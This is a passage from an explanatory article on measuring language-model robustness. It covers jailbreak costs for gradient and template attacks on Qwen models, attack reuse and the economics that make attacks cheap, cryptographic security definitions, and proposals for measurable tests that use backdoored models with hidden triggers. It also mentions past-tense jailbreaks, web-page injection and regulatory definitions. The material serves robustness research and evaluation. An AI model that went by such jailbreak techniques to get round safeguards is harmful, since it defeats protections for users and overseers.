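For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the gradient attack needs about 400 TFLOPs and the templates 23. An attacker can choose the cheapest method, so the model's security is at most

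min over attacks a of C_a

which here is 23. Any attack left out of the test can only lower this figure. Extra safety training raised the cost of the template and rewriting attacks on Qwen3 but made the gradient attack cheaper. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used prompts in natural language and did not prepare the model for the odd strings a gradient search produces. "Not reached" means only that the attack stayed below 50% within ten steps, which was the limit for every method.

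The amount of computing an attack needs also depends on what the attacker wants. On the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the template attack needed about five times as much computing for the hardest category of harm as for the easiest. A model can therefore be easy to attack in one category even if attacks on it need a lot of computing on average.

#### What the attacker actually pays

Measuring an attack by the number of operations it needs makes large models look safer than they are. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the table has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each token takes about 15 times as much computation. This accounts for most of the twentyfold rise in the computation needed for the gradient attack. The larger model was also harder to break, since the gradient attack's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, but the templates' success rate fell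 only from 99% to 94%.

An attacker who uses a commercial chatbot pays by the message or by the month, and the company pays for the computing. The operation totals also include the 8-billion-parameter model that judged every answer, though an attacker who reads the answers does not need a judge model. Ten answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model take only about 3 trillion operations, so most of the 8.2 trillion for the template attack must come from the judge.

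Even a full gradient run, one of the more compute-intensive attacks, took only three to ten hours on a single graphics card for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. That would deter few attackers, so the differences in the table are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is safe.

Reusing an attack can lower its price much further. A variant that beats the example filter will usually work again, so a spammer who spends $10 to find one and sends it a million times pays a thousandth of a cent per message for the search. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that reuse between models was more limited. Strings computed on a model with half a billion parameters worked on a different model with 8 billion in 15% of cases, and further computing on the small model improved this little.

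Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not tailor their attacks to particular defences. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who choose their method after seeing the defence do far better, so the true effort required is probably lower than measured. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their count of operations as only a stand-in for real effort.

Cost is still a valid measure as long as it is the attacker's own cost. Defenders can raise it without improving the model. Suppose the service in the example closes an account after 100 blocked messages and a new account costs $5. Each account gives the attacker a 1% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts and spends about $510 instead of $10. The filter still errs on one variant in 10,000, and its worst-case accuracy is still zero.

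### Attackers with limited computing power

Cryptographers also define security by the attacker's effort, but they ask for far more than a high price. A code counts as secure if no feasible amount of computing gives a realistic chance of breaking it. For a machine-learning model, the corresponding requirement would be

max over attackers A that use at most T steps of Pr [ A finds an error ] ≤ ε

with an enormous T and a tiny ε. The maximum covers every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a risk-compute curve covers only the attacks someone has tried. The example filter clearly fails, since 10,000 cheap steps already give a 63% chance.

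This definition differs from worst-case robustness because an error may exist that no one can find. Suppose a second filter accepts only messages that carry a 128-bit code computed from the message with a secret key. For every forbidden message, some code would be accepted, so this filter's worst-case accuracy is also zero. But an attacker without the key would need about 10³⁸ guesses on average. At a tenth of a cent each, those guesses would cost 10³⁵ dollars, which no attacker could afford. The first filter can be broken for $10, yet both have the same worst-case accuracy.

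The theorems about random bit strings likewise show that errors exist, but not that an attacker can find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether robust learning could take advantage of the difficulty of finding errors. Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, argued that it could.

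The security of a code rests on a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. The practical obstacle is that nobody has a comparable reason to believe that errors in a trained neural network are hard to find, and for image classifiers an attacker can usually find them in seconds using the gradient. A secret code also proves only that someone with the key approved a message, not that the message is harmless. A service that accepts messages from strangers cannot require such a code.

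Cryptographic assumptions can also imply limits on defenders. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses such assumptions to prove that for some language models, possibly contrived ones, no filter can reliably detect harmful prompts if it runs much faster than the model.

Computational security is still a sensible goal for the parts of a system that don't have to interpret meaning. If an assistant accepts orders only in messages with a valid code, an attacker who plants text on a web page cannot forge an order. The assistant's model may still misread the page, but the program around it can refuse any action that lacks a valid order.

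### Smaller problems that can be measured

All of these definitions assume that someone can recognize an error. For the example filter, this means deciding whether each variant that gets through still carries the forbidden message. Suppose that for every variant that does, the filter correctly passes ten others whose meaning was destroyed by the rewording. A judge who cannot tell them apart would count all 11 as errors, report an error rate 11 times too high, and estimate that an attack costs less than a dollar instead of $10.

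In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues argue that research on language models should therefore start with narrower problems. They use a general definition of robustness, the largest change in output that a permitted change in input can cause:

max over x′ in the perturbation set of x of d( f(x), f(x′) )

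Here d is a distance between outputs. For a classifier, d can be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not, but nobody has a reliable distance between two free-text answers from a language model.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest judging attacks by whether they produce an output that is easy to detect, instead of a "harmful" one. One test could cover only requests to use slurs, which a simple program can recognise in the answer. Another could use a model trained to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key, so nobody has to judge the answer. Because the researchers built in the trigger, they also know that a successful prompt exists. They can therefore conclude that a failed attack was too weak, not that the task was impossible, which they can rarely do with ordinary models.

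They also want separate scores for different kinds of harm. Some benchmarks count copying protected text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model loses points for its developer's design choice, even if no attack changes its behaviour.

The strongest argument against simple tests, which Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves, is that models can pass them and still fail in use. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time, a weakness that automatic attacks had missed. Real systems also have filters and monitoring around the model, and testing the model alone may miss weaknesses in how the parts work together. The field's experience with the pixel limit supports this concern. Goodfellow and colleagues chose it as a toy problem that was easy to measure, hoping that solutions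 would carry over to other problems, but Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that they seemed not to.

Schwinn and colleagues reply that simple tests should complement realistic ones, and that not every paper needs to address the whole problem. This is reasonable if researchers keep the two kinds of result separate, as Rando and colleagues also recommend. A better attack on the model with the hidden key is evidence of progress in search methods, but not of how often a commercial chatbot would help a criminal. Gilmer and colleagues disagree with Schwinn and colleagues less than their advice suggests, because Gilmer's group criticizes security claims based on toy problems, while Schwinn's group wants toy problems for basic research.

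### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which has a 2025 edition. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether they happen during training or use. The goals include making a system unavailable, causing wrong outputs and extracting private information. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, which covers jailbreaks. It gives developers a common vocabulary for describing a threat model, much as Gilmer and colleagues wanted, but it does not set a standard that a system must meet. It would classify the attacker in the filter example as having only query access, but it does not determine whether $10 is too cheap.

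Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to give high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of products, an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act treats robustness and cybersecurity separately. The paragraph on robustness calls for systems that are as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The paragraph on cybersecurity covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change a system's use, outputs or performance, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers may have to address.

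If the example filter were part of a high-risk system, its 99.99% accuracy on random variants would be evidence of robustness in the Act's sense, and the $10 attack would fall under cybersecurity. A researcher who calls a model "adversarially robust" is therefore describing what the Act calls cybersecurity. This division is consistent with the evidence that a system can do well under chance conditions and badly under attack. Some attacks are hard to classify, however, because a customer who jailbreaks a service they pay for is arguably not an unauthorised third party.

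Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but it does not specify a perturbation set, a number of tries or an acceptable success rate. Those details will have to come from technical standards and regulators. The requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.
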